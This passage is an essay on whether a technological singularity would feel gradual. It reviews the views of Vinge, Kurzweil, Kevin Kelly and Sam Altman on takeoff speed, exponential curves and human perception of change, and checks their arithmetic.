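Vinge's own list of possibilities, which Hanson had forwarded that morning, had set off the exchange between Lorrey and den Otter. Vinge distinguished three for planning purposes. The first was that the singularity might not happen, or might not be recognisable. The second was a hard takeoff, in which superhuman intelligence would arrive within hours or months, and the third was a soft takeoff, which would take years or decades. Grouping an unrecognisable singularity with none at all makes sense for a planner, who could not act differently in the two cases, though the difference would matter greatly to a historian.

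Hanson thought this conceded almost everything. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge left his dramatic opinions about speed out of the concept and would not defend them.

Vinge said how he would bet, though he called betting foolish. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, in which intelligence would arise across many small connected devices. The next most likely was no singularity, because engineers would never learn to manage complex software. The amplification of human intelligence tied for third with a scenario he called Metaman, after a book by Gregory Stock. In that scenario, people and their machines merge into a single global organism, and Vinge expected the takeoff to be very "gentle".

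But Vinge hoped for a slow transition, which he told More would be "ever so much safer". He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good and each taking greater risks as the final hours approached. He thought that might end in extinction. Even a soft takeoff would need care, because it would make working out what superhuman minds might be like "a matter of life and death". Vinge also recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference who thought the gentle Metaman version had already happened, centuries ago.

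## Ray Kurzweil: a smooth curve that looks like a rupture from outside

Max More didn't specify how fast his surge would be, but Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave figures and named a year. Kurzweil had developed scanners, speech recognition and a machine that reads print aloud to blind people. He first plotted technological trends for business reasons. In *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001), a talk for the website Edge, he explained that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready for their inventions when they finish them, so he needed to know what the world would be like by the time he finished his.

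The plots led him to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil counted five kinds in computing (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and chips) and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. He sees this as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thinks has been accelerating since life began.

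The law applies to totals. In questions and answers for his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil agreed that nobody can predict which company or technical standard will succeed. He compared technology to a gas, which behaves predictably as a whole although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. This is a good reason to expect a smooth curve while thousands of separate projects contribute to it, but a poor one if a single machine did most of the world's research, as in Good's intelligence explosion, because there would be few separate projects to average.

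*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an essay on the website LessWrong, objects instead that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his examples and doesn't mention the many technologies that have broken his law. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil accepts that growth is slower outside information technology, but expects everything important to become information technology eventually.

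Kurzweil told More in 2002 that two world wars had not dented the underlying trends, and that the Great Depression had been only a slight deviation. He meant that the trends are robust. But if the worst upheavals of the twentieth century barely appear on his graphs, we cannot use the graphs to predict whether the next upheaval will feel gradual.

### Why people expect too little

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of the 2005 book, Kurzweil distinguishes the "intuitive linear" view of the future, in which change continues at its current rate, from the "historical exponential" view, in which the rate itself keeps growing. He thinks almost everyone he meets takes the linear view, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight.

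One of his examples is the human genome. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and some doubted that anyone could finish within fifteen years. If the amount they transcribe doubles every year, the biochemists finish in the fourteenth year, even though after seven years they have done little more than 1 percent and the doubters seem to be right.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate at which people replace their fundamental technical methods doubles every decade. The table compares the progress someone would expect if today's rate continued with the progress his estimate implies. The unit is one year of progress at today's rate.

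| Years ahead | Progress expected on the linear view | Progress if the rate doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 25 | 25 | 67 |
| 50 | 50 | 447 |
| 100 | 100 | 14,759 |

Kurzweil estimates that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, which is roughly the total if each decade is counted at the rate of progress reached by its end.

Over a single year the linear view is wrong by about 4 percent, and the error is no larger in later years as long as the doubling time stays the same. Someone who updates her expectations every year will therefore never be far wrong about the next one. If she forms her expectations at twenty and never changes them, the progress she sees by seventy will be nine times what she expected. Kurzweil uses the linear view to explain why the future will surprise people, but the same habit could make each year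 feel much like the one before.

But the amount she would have to take in keeps growing. After a century of such doublings, each day would bring nearly three years of progress at the original rate.

A year of progress is hard to define or measure. Kurzweil's evidence includes fifteen lists, by different compilers, of key events in the history of life and technology. In these lists, the gaps between events shrink towards the present. But all the compilers may have known recent events in more detail than remote ones, and combining their lists would not remove that bias.

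### Enlarging the lake

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that before the middle of the century technology would be growing so fast that the curve would look vertical. The growth rates would still be finite, but to "unenhanced biological humanity", meaning people who had not merged with the technology, the changes would "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". The singularity also looks like a break to us now, but he expected our ability to understand it to change.

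Kurzweil illustrated exponential growth with a parable about a man who stays home to make sure lily pads don't cover his lake. The pads double every few days, but for months he sees only tiny patches. When they cover less than 1 percent of the water, he decides it is safe to take his family on holiday. Seven doublings later, the pads cover the whole lake and his fish are dead.

The lilies' doubling time stayed constant, but their growth became a disaster because the lake had a fixed size. Kurzweil thinks the biological brain also has an effectively fixed capacity, so technology that keeps doubling must eventually overwhelm it. Merging with the technology would expand that capacity as the technology grew.

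In the 2005 version of Kurzweil's plan, billions of robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain through its capillaries and work with its neurons. The nonbiological part of each mind would at least double in power every year and would predominate by the 2030s. Someone whose understanding grew as fast as the surrounding technology might find the world no harder to follow in 2045 than in 2035. This is Kurzweil's main support for the claim that the singularity would feel gradual to those living through it, and it applies only to people who merge with the technology.

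Kurzweil considered the objection that acceleration must stop once it becomes too fast for people to follow, and replied that machines would carry on the work. That requires only machines that can do research, so the curve could keep rising smoothly even if nobody merged with them and every human being remained an unenhanced observer.

Yudkowsky thinks machines will probably reach superhuman intelligence before people who merge with them do. In an interview answer reprinted in *Yudkowsky disagreement with Kurzweil* (2016), he compared merging to fitting a horse with a robotic exoskeleton. Engineers could not attempt that until a hundred years after they had built cars, and the horse would still lose the race. Kurzweil himself expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029, before people merge with them during the 2030s. People could follow the change only if the machines did not get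 too far ahead before the merger.

### Comprehensible to someone

In his 2002 conversation with More, Kurzweil accepted the idea of a surge. He said a "wall" would require infinite change, whereas exponential growth only looks infinite to someone who can't keep up with it. He also accepted that the prediction horizon could keep moving back, because people would be improving their own ability to understand. Changes that nobody could follow today might be comprehensible by the time they happened. He then claimed, more cautiously, that the changes would always be "comprehensible to someone", though perhaps only to a superintelligence at the leading edge.

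Kurzweil's claim is too weak to distinguish a surge from a sudden break. If a machine redesigned itself and transformed the world overnight, it would presumably still understand what it had done. Vinge could have accepted the claim and still expected a hard takeoff.

The claim also allows the "someone" to change from one stage to the next, like the runners in a relay race. There might always be some mind that could follow the latest stage of a singularity, even if no single mind had followed every stage. To experience the whole change as gradual, a person would have to follow all of it.

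More's reply gave another reason to doubt that the change would feel smooth. He described psychological and cultural factors as "future shock absorbers", which would slow the effects of new technology until people learned to understand and adjust their own minds. He thought major advances of that kind would probably come only near the singularity. Kurzweil's equations might therefore overstate early progress and understate progress in the last stages, when practice caught up with technology.

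Kurzweil has described the experience of people who decline to merge with machines in two ways. In 2001 he said they "really won't notice it", except that machines would seem to be their "transcendent servants". In 2005 he again described the machines as servants, but said such people would see a rupture in history. Perhaps both would happen, to different people. He expects the machines to need only a trivial part of their intelligence to look after biological people. Someone who just enjoyed the service might therefore notice little, while someone who tried to find out what else the machines were doing would be unable to understand it. The first person's calm would not be evidence that the change was gradual, because she would be missing most of it.

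Kurzweil gave these worries to Molly, a woman from 2004, in an imaginary dialogue at the end of his chapter. Molly fears that the machines will keep her "happy and in the dark". A machine from 2048 promises that she will be able to grasp what it is doing if she really wants to, but she would have to accept enhancement. Kurzweil, also a character in the dialogue, tells her that the machines will preserve biological people just as we seek to preserve the rainforest, and she replies that this is just what she was afraid of.

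### Face to face with Vinge

Kurzweil and Vinge discussed the singularity online in June 2002, in a chat published as *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*. They largely agreed about how it would feel. Kurzweil said that an event horizon appears different from inside a black hole, and that people who merged with the technology would keep up and see no "rip in the fabric". Vinge replied that it depends on who the observer is, a point Moravec had once made to him. But Kurzweil also said that people would have to merge to avoid being "crushed", which is hard to reconcile with his promise later in the chat that unenhanced people would have devoted servants.

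Kurzweil and Vinge disagreed more about pace. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked why superintelligent machines in 2029 would not "tear the fabric of human understanding" until the 2040s. Kurzweil replied that history would not change as soon as a machine passed the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's written conversation from a person's. He said the machines would still have to multiply, improve and combine with nanotechnology. Vinge thought the second and third generations of machines might arrive within weeks. If they did, people would have no time to merge with them, so nobody would be in the position from which Kurzweil says the change looks smooth.

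Kurzweil and Vinge also disagreed over whether the machines would be us. Kurzweil insisted that this was not "an alien invasion", because the new intelligence would come from human civilisation, and that machines would be closer to us than ants are. "The early machines anyway," Vinge added. Kurzweil called that a good point but maintained that people would evolve into the machines. In his 2005 book he went further and wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". If those machines count as human, he can truthfully say that "we" will be able to follow the change even if nobody now alive can.

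Kurzweil expected people to cope, as they had before, and doubted that many would choose to return to the short, hard lives of two centuries earlier. Vinge also leaned towards optimism, but he warned that people's past success might have been luck, since only a civilisation that has survived its dangers can look back and see its success as inevitable.

An audience member asked whether people would notice the singularity when it happened. Vinge said he knew people who half-seriously thought it already had. Kurzweil said that life would "appear progressively more exciting" and that the acceleration was already palpable. So he expected participants to feel the speed and keep up with it.

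### A date on a smooth curve

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045. He estimated that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, traces this estimate to the computing capacity produced each year.

Kurzweil can consistently put a date on a smooth curve, as economists do with hyperinflation, but the date depends on the threshold. If capacity doubles every year, a threshold of a million would put the singularity in about 2035, and a trillion would put it in about 2055. These dates would be closer together if growth sped up, as Kurzweil expected.

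He also defined the singularity as the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. That point depends on people as well as machines, so it need not coincide with any particular increase in computing capacity. Chislenko thought most people had already reached it by 1998.

In 2002, Kurzweil compared his estimate with More's and explained why he had chosen 2045 over 2029. He said a machine that passed the Turing test would be a milestone, but biotechnology, nanotechnology and other technologies would need more time to mature before they altered human identity. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of his 2024 book, similarly calls machine sentience "a mile marker, not an endgame" in his thinking. Kurzweil therefore doesn't make the strong claim that the transition would have no markers.

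More feared that naming a specific time would lead people to treat the singularity as a kind of salvation, a "Future Rapture" that others would bring about for them. He already knew of advocates of life extension who didn't exercise or eat well because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died.

### What Kurzweil holds now

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps 2045 as the date of the singularity, which he calls a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our present intelligence. As the shift happens, he writes, "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". He now expects people to do this by connecting the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. But he also warns that many workers will suffer economic disruption, and that "our very survival is in question" if people fail to meet the challenges.

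In 2005 Kurzweil thought progress was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", but Kevin Kelly soon disputed that such a stage existed. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that the curve had started to steepen sharply in the early 2020s, and that "we have kept on schedule". His own figures make this doubtful for computing, where growth was smooth and very fast but did not accelerate as he had predicted. In the some 18 years after the 2005 book came out, the computing power a dollar could buy grew about 11,200-fold, which is between 13 and 14 doublings, or one every 16 months. In 2005 he had put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to shrink. Even a constant doubling time of one year would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 260,000.

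He also admits that smooth growth in computing can produce abrupt changes in what machines can do. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said that machines would not be able to describe an image without another cycle of basic research, which he thought would take at least two decades. The next month, Google introduced a system that could do it. Kurzweil observes that such a goal seems uniquely human until a machine reaches it, and then we think less of the achievement. If so, people may be startled by each advance but later remember the progress as fairly gradual.

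Kurzweil expects opinion about human-level AI to shift gradually too. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he told the podcaster Peter Diamandis that many things in 2026 would "remind us of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, but that people would not be convinced. He said that might change in 2027 or 2028, and he kept his forecast of 2029. He sounded less reassuring about 2045 in an interview for BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, describing the singularity as the point at which "we no longer have control of AI". People might still be able to follow what was happening after that.

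Kurzweil responds to the loss of control by saying that the AI will be part of us. In a quotation on TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil* page, he says that people who have merged with AI won't be able to tell whether an idea comes from their biological part. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes AI as "a way of us expanding who we are". The same article quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", which would mean that people who enhance themselves could end their lives without knowing it.

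Kurzweil has found the same difficulty in his own theory. In *Who am I — What am I*, an essay he selected for republication in 2020, he argues that a perfect copy of him would not be him, so destroying the original would end him. Replacing him bit by bit would have the same result as copying him and destroying the original, so it would seem to end him too. Yet his body already replaces its matter all the time, and he wonders whether someone else who merely seems a lot like him is constantly taking his place.

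## Kevin Kelly: always near and never arriving

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected to Kurzweil putting a date on his smooth curve. He argued that the singularity would look equally close from every point on such a curve, so no point could be its date. Kelly was a sympathetic critic, and in an endorsement included in Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*, he called the claims of Kurzweil's 2005 book outrageous but "plausible in small detail".

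Kelly published his objections in early 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. Michael Lorrey had concluded in 1998 that nobody would ever reach the singularity, but Kelly gave new reasons. The best known of his four arguments is about how people draw graphs, and the one he considered most important is about what a participant can perceive.

### Immortality and three kinds of mind

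Kelly began with Kurzweil's claim that anyone who lives until the 2040s may live forever. He compared this to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to lift believers bodily into heaven. He objected that greater intelligence would not guarantee immortality, since minds might be hard to move out of their bodies, for example, or death might be too difficult a problem to solve quickly. The hope of immortality has little bearing on whether the change would feel sudden, but it may explain why people want a date for the singularity, since anyone hoping to survive until then needs to know how long they must stay alive.

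Kelly next argued that intelligence may be unable to bootstrap itself. By his estimate, a chimp is hundreds of times smarter than an ant, but it still can't make a mind smarter than its own. He distinguished three types of mind. Type 1 can imagine another intelligence but cannot build one. Type 2 can build a copy of itself but nothing much smarter. Type 3 can build a mind smart enough to make a still smarter one. Good's intelligence explosion requires a Type 3 mind to start it, and Kelly pointed out that people merely assume they are Type 3. If they aren't, greater intelligence may have to evolve slowly.

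Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that chimps fall just short of what it takes to create technology, in part because their thumbs can't handle tools well. He said people had already begun to model regions of their own brains, and he expected them to work out the principles of all several hundred regions within about twenty years.

Those twenty years have passed. In The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition*, written in February 2026, Kelly said that language models are already far better than people at reasoning from what they have read, though they don't learn from their mistakes on the job. In August he added that nobody yet has a theory of how intelligence works, in people or in machines. If both claims are right, people have built machines that surpass them in some ways without first understanding their own minds. That weakens his chimp comparison,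 but it also makes his three types hard to apply, because a machine can be much smarter than its makers in one way and less capable in another.

### A countdown that stops early

Kelly's third argument starts from a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's book. The chart plots major events in the history of life and technology, with the number of years before the present on the horizontal axis and the number of years until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. The points fall close to a straight line across almost all of that history and stop about 30 years before the book appeared.

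In *The Singularity*, a post for the *Washington Monthly*, Kevin Drum (2005) called it cheating to stop the chart there. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum already believed Kurzweil's forecast. The timing mattered to him because he was 46, and he complained that, on this evidence, the singularity should be imminent instead of 40 years away.

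In Drum's figures, the gap after each event is roughly a quarter of the time from that event to the present. Ten thousand years ago the gap was about 2,500 years, a century ago it was 25 years, and a month ago it would be a week. Under this rule, infinitely many events fit in before the present. There should have been about twenty major inventions between 30 years ago and one month ago, nine of them in the final year, but nobody in 2005 had noticed them.

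Kelly thought the chart would have looked the same at almost any time in history. If Benjamin Franklin had lived to draw it in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening then.

Whether Kelly is right about Franklin depends on why the line is straight. If history really followed the rule, with the gaps shrinking towards 2005, Franklin would have found in 1800 that the last three gaps lasted about 120, 90 and 70 years. On a chart that counts back from 1800, these points flatten out, and nobody would extend them to a gap of one week. If the line instead reflects the compilers' fuller knowledge of recent events, Franklin would have included inventions that a compiler in 2005 would leave out, and his line could have been as straight as Kurzweil's. Franklin's chart would therefore match Kurzweil's only in the second case, in which the line is poor evidence that progress has accelerated.

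Kelly also mistook the straight line on Kurzweil's chart for exponential growth. An exponential looks straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Both axes of Kurzweil's chart are logarithmic, so a straight line with this slope means the gaps between events shrink to nothing at a definite date, a finite-time singularity. That date is the present only because the horizontal axis counts back from the present.

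Kurzweil gave Kelly the same answer he had emailed to Drum. He wrote that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. To look ahead, he said, a forecaster must put time on a linear axis and check that nothing will stop the growth. He is right that the line can't extend into the future. On the chart, the step from ten years ago to one year ago is as long as the step from one year ago to a tenth of a year ago, so the line never reaches the present.

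But Drum had extended the line only to the previous month, so those thirty years had already passed. If the line described a real regularity, it should have held for them too. Either the regularity had ended, or nobody could yet tell which recent inventions would count as major. In either case, the chart can't support a countdown, despite its title.

### The knee moves with the axis

Kelly's more general claim is about ordinary exponential growth, and it is largely correct mathematically. If a quantity doubles every year, its value n years ago was 1/2ⁿ of its value today, whatever today's date is. The table applies this to a curve drawn on a page 20 centimetres high, with the latest value at the top.

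| Years before the right-hand edge | Share of the latest value | Height on the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 cm |
| 1 | 1/2 | 10 cm |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5 cm |
| 5 | 1/32 | 6 mm |
| 7 | 1/128 | 1.6 mm |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.2 mm |

Ten years before the edge, the curve is less than the width of a pencil line above the axis. It seems to take off a few years later, at what Kurzweil calls the knee. If the knee is where the curve reaches 1 percent of the height of the page, it always comes about 6.6 years before the edge, because 6.6 yearly doublings multiply the height by about 100. The knee falls in 1998 on a chart that ends in 2005, in 2018 on one that ends in 2025, and in 2038 on a forecast drawn to 2045, though the growth rate is the same in all three.

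Defining the knee by steepness has the same problem. On a square graph that covers 20 years, the curve reaches 45 degrees just under four years before the right edge, and on one that covers a century, about six years before. Kurzweil saw the knee beginning around 2005 and the curve then steepening sharply in the early 2020s. Anyone who redraws an ordinary exponential every few years will see a recent steepening each time.

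Philip Winston illustrated the point with a set of drawings, which Kelly added to his essay. In the first, progress becomes almost vertical 30 years from now. Winston then extended the curve by ten years and shrank it to fit the page. The part that had looked vertical now lay flat along the bottom, and a new vertical part appeared at the edge. Extending the curve another ten years flattened that part too. In the final drawing, Winston used a logarithmic vertical axis, and the curve became a straight line with no steep part.

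Kelly made two claims that the drawings don't support. He wrote that the slope is infinite at whatever point the chart ends, but the slope of an exponential curve is finite everywhere. For a quantity that doubles every year, the slope is about 69 percent of the current value per year. He also concluded that the singularity is "meaningless". The drawings show only that nobody can find a singularity by looking for a bend in an exponential curve, and a singularity might be something other than a bend.

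### Levels that stay put

Kurzweil accepted most of this. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". But he denied that he had ever used the term to mean a point of infinity. His metaphor was the event horizon, which is hard to see past from outside, though people can still reason about what lies beyond it. Kelly conflates the two images, describing the singularity both as the threshold around a black hole and as a climb towards infinity, so in part of his third argument he disputes a claim that neither Kurzweil nor Vinge was making.

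Kurzweil's better point was that smooth growth becomes explosive when it reaches levels that change the world. When the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, doubled three times from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network again doubled three times, from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second transformed ordinary life.

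The difference is that the network was doubling while the number of people who might use it, which the curve doesn't show, was growing much more slowly. A network of eighty thousand nodes was too small for a shop or a bank to bother with, but one of eighty million was large enough. The date when the network reaches a given size also doesn't depend on how anyone draws the graph. A network that doubles every year from 10,000 nodes will pass 10 million after ten years and a billion after nearly seventeen. Even a tenfold mistake about which size matters moves the date by only 3.3 years.

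A fixed level can also define the knee of the curve. If the top of the graph represents full cover of Kurzweil's lake, the scale is fixed, and the lilies' last 6.6 doublings, from 1 percent cover to full cover, are the same for every observer. Kelly is right that the curve has no special shape at any point, but it can still cross a level that matters on a real date, as Kurzweil claims.

But crossing a level needn't feel like an explosion. In a second post, Princeton CITP returned to its savings account and observed that growth at 1 percent a year is exponential but will never make the saver suddenly rich. An account with $1,000 would take about 700 years to reach $1 million. The last 6.6 doublings would take some 460 of those years, so no saver would live through more than a small part of them. A network that doubles every year would go through as many doublings well within one person's career.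 In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a February 2026 Hacker News discussion of Kelly's essay, a commenter similarly argued that exponential curves may look the same from everywhere, but progress as large as the industrial revolution would still be a big deal if it happened within one human lifetime.

Kelly could reply that every age has its own "transformative levels". Steam power transformed one century and the internet another, and people in 3006 will presumably be approaching something just as important to them. If "the singularity" means the next great transformation, it will always be near. But if it means a particular change, such as machines taking over research from people, it can happen only once. Kurzweil left himself open to this reply by referring to "transformative levels" without saying in his answer which level would count. His internet example also suggests a transformation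 spread over several years, which people could date roughly but not to the day.

### Neurons, cavemen and sleepers

Kelly's fourth argument is that people inside a transition to a new level cannot perceive it until they have arrived. He expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary, with no cataclysm, until people slowly recognised that they had possessed new powers for some time. Things would speed up, but the speed would hide the real change, which was in "the rules of the game".

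Kelly's main example is the brain. A single neuron could not imagine a mind, yet he wrote that from the neuron's point of view, the journey from a few cells to many to an alert mind would seem slow and smooth.

He also retold a friend's story about cavemen chewing bones around a fire 100,000 years ago. One of them announces that they are all talking. The others have no idea what he means, ask whether he has finished his bone, and suspect that he has been drinking again.

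This argument doesn't follow from the one about graphs and fits poorly with it. In that one, the singularity is an illusion that appears wherever someone stops drawing the curve. Here Kelly says that the coming shift is real and that people will see the discontinuity in retrospect, in which case historians might be able to date it. His third argument requires the strong no-marker claim, but his fourth supports only the weak one. We also can't infer what people will notice from a curve without a bend, since shoppers notice hyperinflation within days even when prices rise smoothly.

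Kelly's idea is most convincing when applied to a child learning to speak. She can't think "now I can talk" until she more or less can, and by then most of the change is over. Some changes do supply the concepts people need to recognise them. But people can feel a change without understanding it. Vinge's goldfish would understand nothing about drainage, yet it would notice if someone drained the pond. Kelly gives a reason to think people might not understand what was happening to them, but his conclusion that life will appear ordinary is a further claim.

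Kelly's neuron comparison does little to support that further claim. A neuron has no point of view, so change can't seem slow or smooth to it, and it wouldn't notice if its brain doubled in size overnight. People, unlike neurons, can study the whole they belong to. They count populations, measure economies and read history, and some write about the singularity. The comparison also isn't reassuring about how people would fare, because a growing brain loses a great many of its neurons.

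In the story of the cavemen, one of them correctly describes the change while it is happening, and the joke is that nobody believes him. If the singularity were like that, some people would notice it while living through it and argue with their friends about it.

The story is also an invention. Kelly assumes that the first speakers acquired language too gradually to notice, but he offers no evidence for this. Speech leaves no fossils, and scholars still disagree about whether language developed over hundreds of thousands of years or appeared fairly quickly. Kelly makes the same claim about writing, where it is less plausible. The Cherokee who learned to read in the 1820s, using the script Sequoyah had just created, knew they had gained something new.

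When Kelly described his idea to the technology writer Esther Dyson, she compared it to waking up. A dreamer doesn't know that she could wake up, but afterwards she understands what happened. This fits the claim that people recognise a new level only on reaching it. But the comparison is a poor match for a slow, unnoticed transition, because waking often takes seconds and the sleeper notices at once.

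People can also notice a change without being able to date it. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) announced in January that artificial general intelligence had been achieved, and added, "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know". People who define the term differently would dispute this. But if Sloan is right, he has recognised a new level soon after living through the change, and still cannot say when it happened. That supports the weak no-marker claim and counts against Kelly's view that recognition must come long afterwards.

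### What Kelly has said since

Two years after the essay, in *Thinkism* (2008), Kelly gave a stronger reason to expect slow change. He imagined that a machine smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". He called the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". To learn how cells age, researchers must run experiments on living cells, whose metabolism nobody can speed up. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need to build a collider to discover new particles.

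Unlike the argument about graphs, this one includes a cause of delay, the wait for experimental results. More had also pointed to this cause in 1998. When the essay was later republished, a reader objected that scientists increasingly experiment on detailed computer models, where running the experiment and thinking about it are the same thing. Kelly had anticipated this objection, and replied that someone must still test the models against reality at reality's own pace.

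Protein folding, which Kelly mentioned as something a superhuman machine was supposed to solve in hours, offers evidence for both sides. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, and could then predict new ones very quickly. Slow experiments may therefore limit a science for a long time and then suddenly stop limiting much of it.

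Kelly ends *Thinkism* by calling the singularity an illusion that is always near "but never arriving". A few sentences later, he says that people will one day realise it has already happened. Taken literally, these statements conflict in the same way as his third and fourth arguments. Perhaps he meant that the instant version would never come and that people would later use the name for a slower change.

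In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) called superhuman machines a myth. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation, which he co-founded, he thought forecasts of them rested on misperceptions and lacked evidence. By 2026 he was writing that language models exceed people in book learning, though he still treated general intelligence in machines as an open question.

After Kelly republished the 2006 essay in early 2026, a reader's comment led him to concede the main problem with it. The reader accepted that no point on an exponential is special as a rate of growth, but said that the singularity had really always been about phase transitions, in which a steady change in one thing produces an abrupt change in another. Water that cools by one degree an hour stays liquid for hours and then freezes. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had confused this kind of transition with an intelligence explosion,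 and wrote that a phase transition could come "any day now".

This is a large concession from someone who had told readers to expect a century of ordinary life. The temperature curve of cooling water has no upward bend, yet the water freezes at a definite temperature, and the change is hard to miss. A smooth curve of computing power would not rule out a similar break in how people live.

Kelly's other writing from 2026 makes the absence of a marker sound much less comfortable than it did in 2006. In *Our Uncertain Uncertainties* he describes a scenario he hopes will not happen, in which AI keeps advancing but each advance makes the old questions harder to answer. By 2029 people still don't know whether general intelligence in machines is possible or whether AI has disrupted employment. He lists signs that the scenario has come true, including leading researchers disagreeing publicly about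 whether such intelligence has already arrived, and anxiety rising to medical levels. People in this scenario would suffer from not knowing when the great change happened, or whether it had.

In October 2026, in *Swarm Intelligence*, Kelly returned to the idea of a change that nobody sees. He suggests that in fifty years countless small AIs may surround people like air, and that people may stop perceiving them. This describes life after people have grown used to the technology, so it doesn't show that they would miss its arrival. No single company or government would control the swarm. People would notice it mainly when it broke down, and Kelly considers a sudden collapse one of its chief dangers.

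## What AI executives have said, and which ideas they inherited

Until the 2020s, mostly novelists, philosophers and futurists wrote about the idea of a smooth singularity. Then AI executives took it up, and some announced that the singularity had begun. The best-known statement is *The Gentle Singularity*, which Altman published on 10 June 2025. Nearly 600,000 people had read it by the following April, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026).

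### How the essay argues

Altman wrote that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, yet the world was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He said machines were already smarter than people in many ways, but robots did not walk the streets and people still died of disease.

Altman attributed much of this to habit. Someone amazed that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel. He thought everything to come would follow this pattern, with wonders becoming routine and then "table stakes", the least that anyone expects.

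The essay forecasts systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do useful work in 2027. In the 2030s, it forecasts enough intelligence and energy that people could in theory have anything else. Scientists might solve high-energy physics one year, and people might begin to colonise space the next. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but people would still love their families and swim in lakes, and the world would be getting rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. Living through this would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

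To support that last claim, Altman asks readers to think how the prospect of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what the five years were actually like. The comparison is a fair warning that people are bad at predicting their own reactions, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s unless change continues at a similar rate. Elsewhere in the essay, Altman gives reasons to think it won't. AI speeds up AI research, and robots may soon build more robots. If researchers can do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, he writes, the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different".

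A decade's work in a year is ten times the present pace, and a decade's work in a month is 120 times. Five years at the slower rate would produce as much research as fifty years at the present pace, and five years at the faster rate would produce as much as six hundred. Altman's curve could still have no jumps, but its doubling time would shrink, so it would no longer look the same from every point. Fortune (2025) inferred from the essay's title that he counted himself among those who expect a fairly slow takeoff, but his numbers are also consistent with a fast one.

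### When gradual was a warning

Altman had described a gradual transition eight years earlier, in *The Merge* (2017), and it worried him then. A popular topic in Silicon Valley was the year in which humans and machines would merge, and most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. Altman wrote that people used to call this the singularity, but that word implies a single moment, and the merge now looked like a gradual process. He believed it had begun a few years before. Phones, he wrote, told people what to do, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines decided what they thought.

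Sam Altman wrote that "gradual processes are hard to notice", which alarmed him because he thought humans were already merging with machines. He had become addicted to the internet. In a footnote he wrote that he could still remember having an attention span, whereas his friends' young children "don't even know that's something they should miss". If he was right, those children would report no change at all. He wanted the whole world to take the merge much more seriously, because worldwide coordination takes time.

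He did not expect the process to stay slow, either. Hardware was improving exponentially and the number of people working on AI was growing exponentially, and he warned that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". Strictly, multiplying two exponentials gives only a faster exponential. If each doubles every two years, their product doubles every year. In a true double exponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before. People might get used to growth with a fixed doubling time, but a true double exponential would keep exceeding whatever pace they had got used to.

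Hudson (2017) objected in *We're not in the merge*, a reply from the same week, that Altman had conflated two ideas. The traditional singularity is the point at which machines improve so fast that there is no use predicting the future. The merge is the point at which human intelligence might speed up too, which assumes that the machines will want to bring people along. Hudson was fairly sure the merge had not started, and Altman's examples support that view. A feed that changes a woman's mood has influenced her, as newspapers and advertisements always did, but it hasn't made her better at following what the machines are doing, as Kurzweil's merger was supposed to.

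### Inertia instead of a curve

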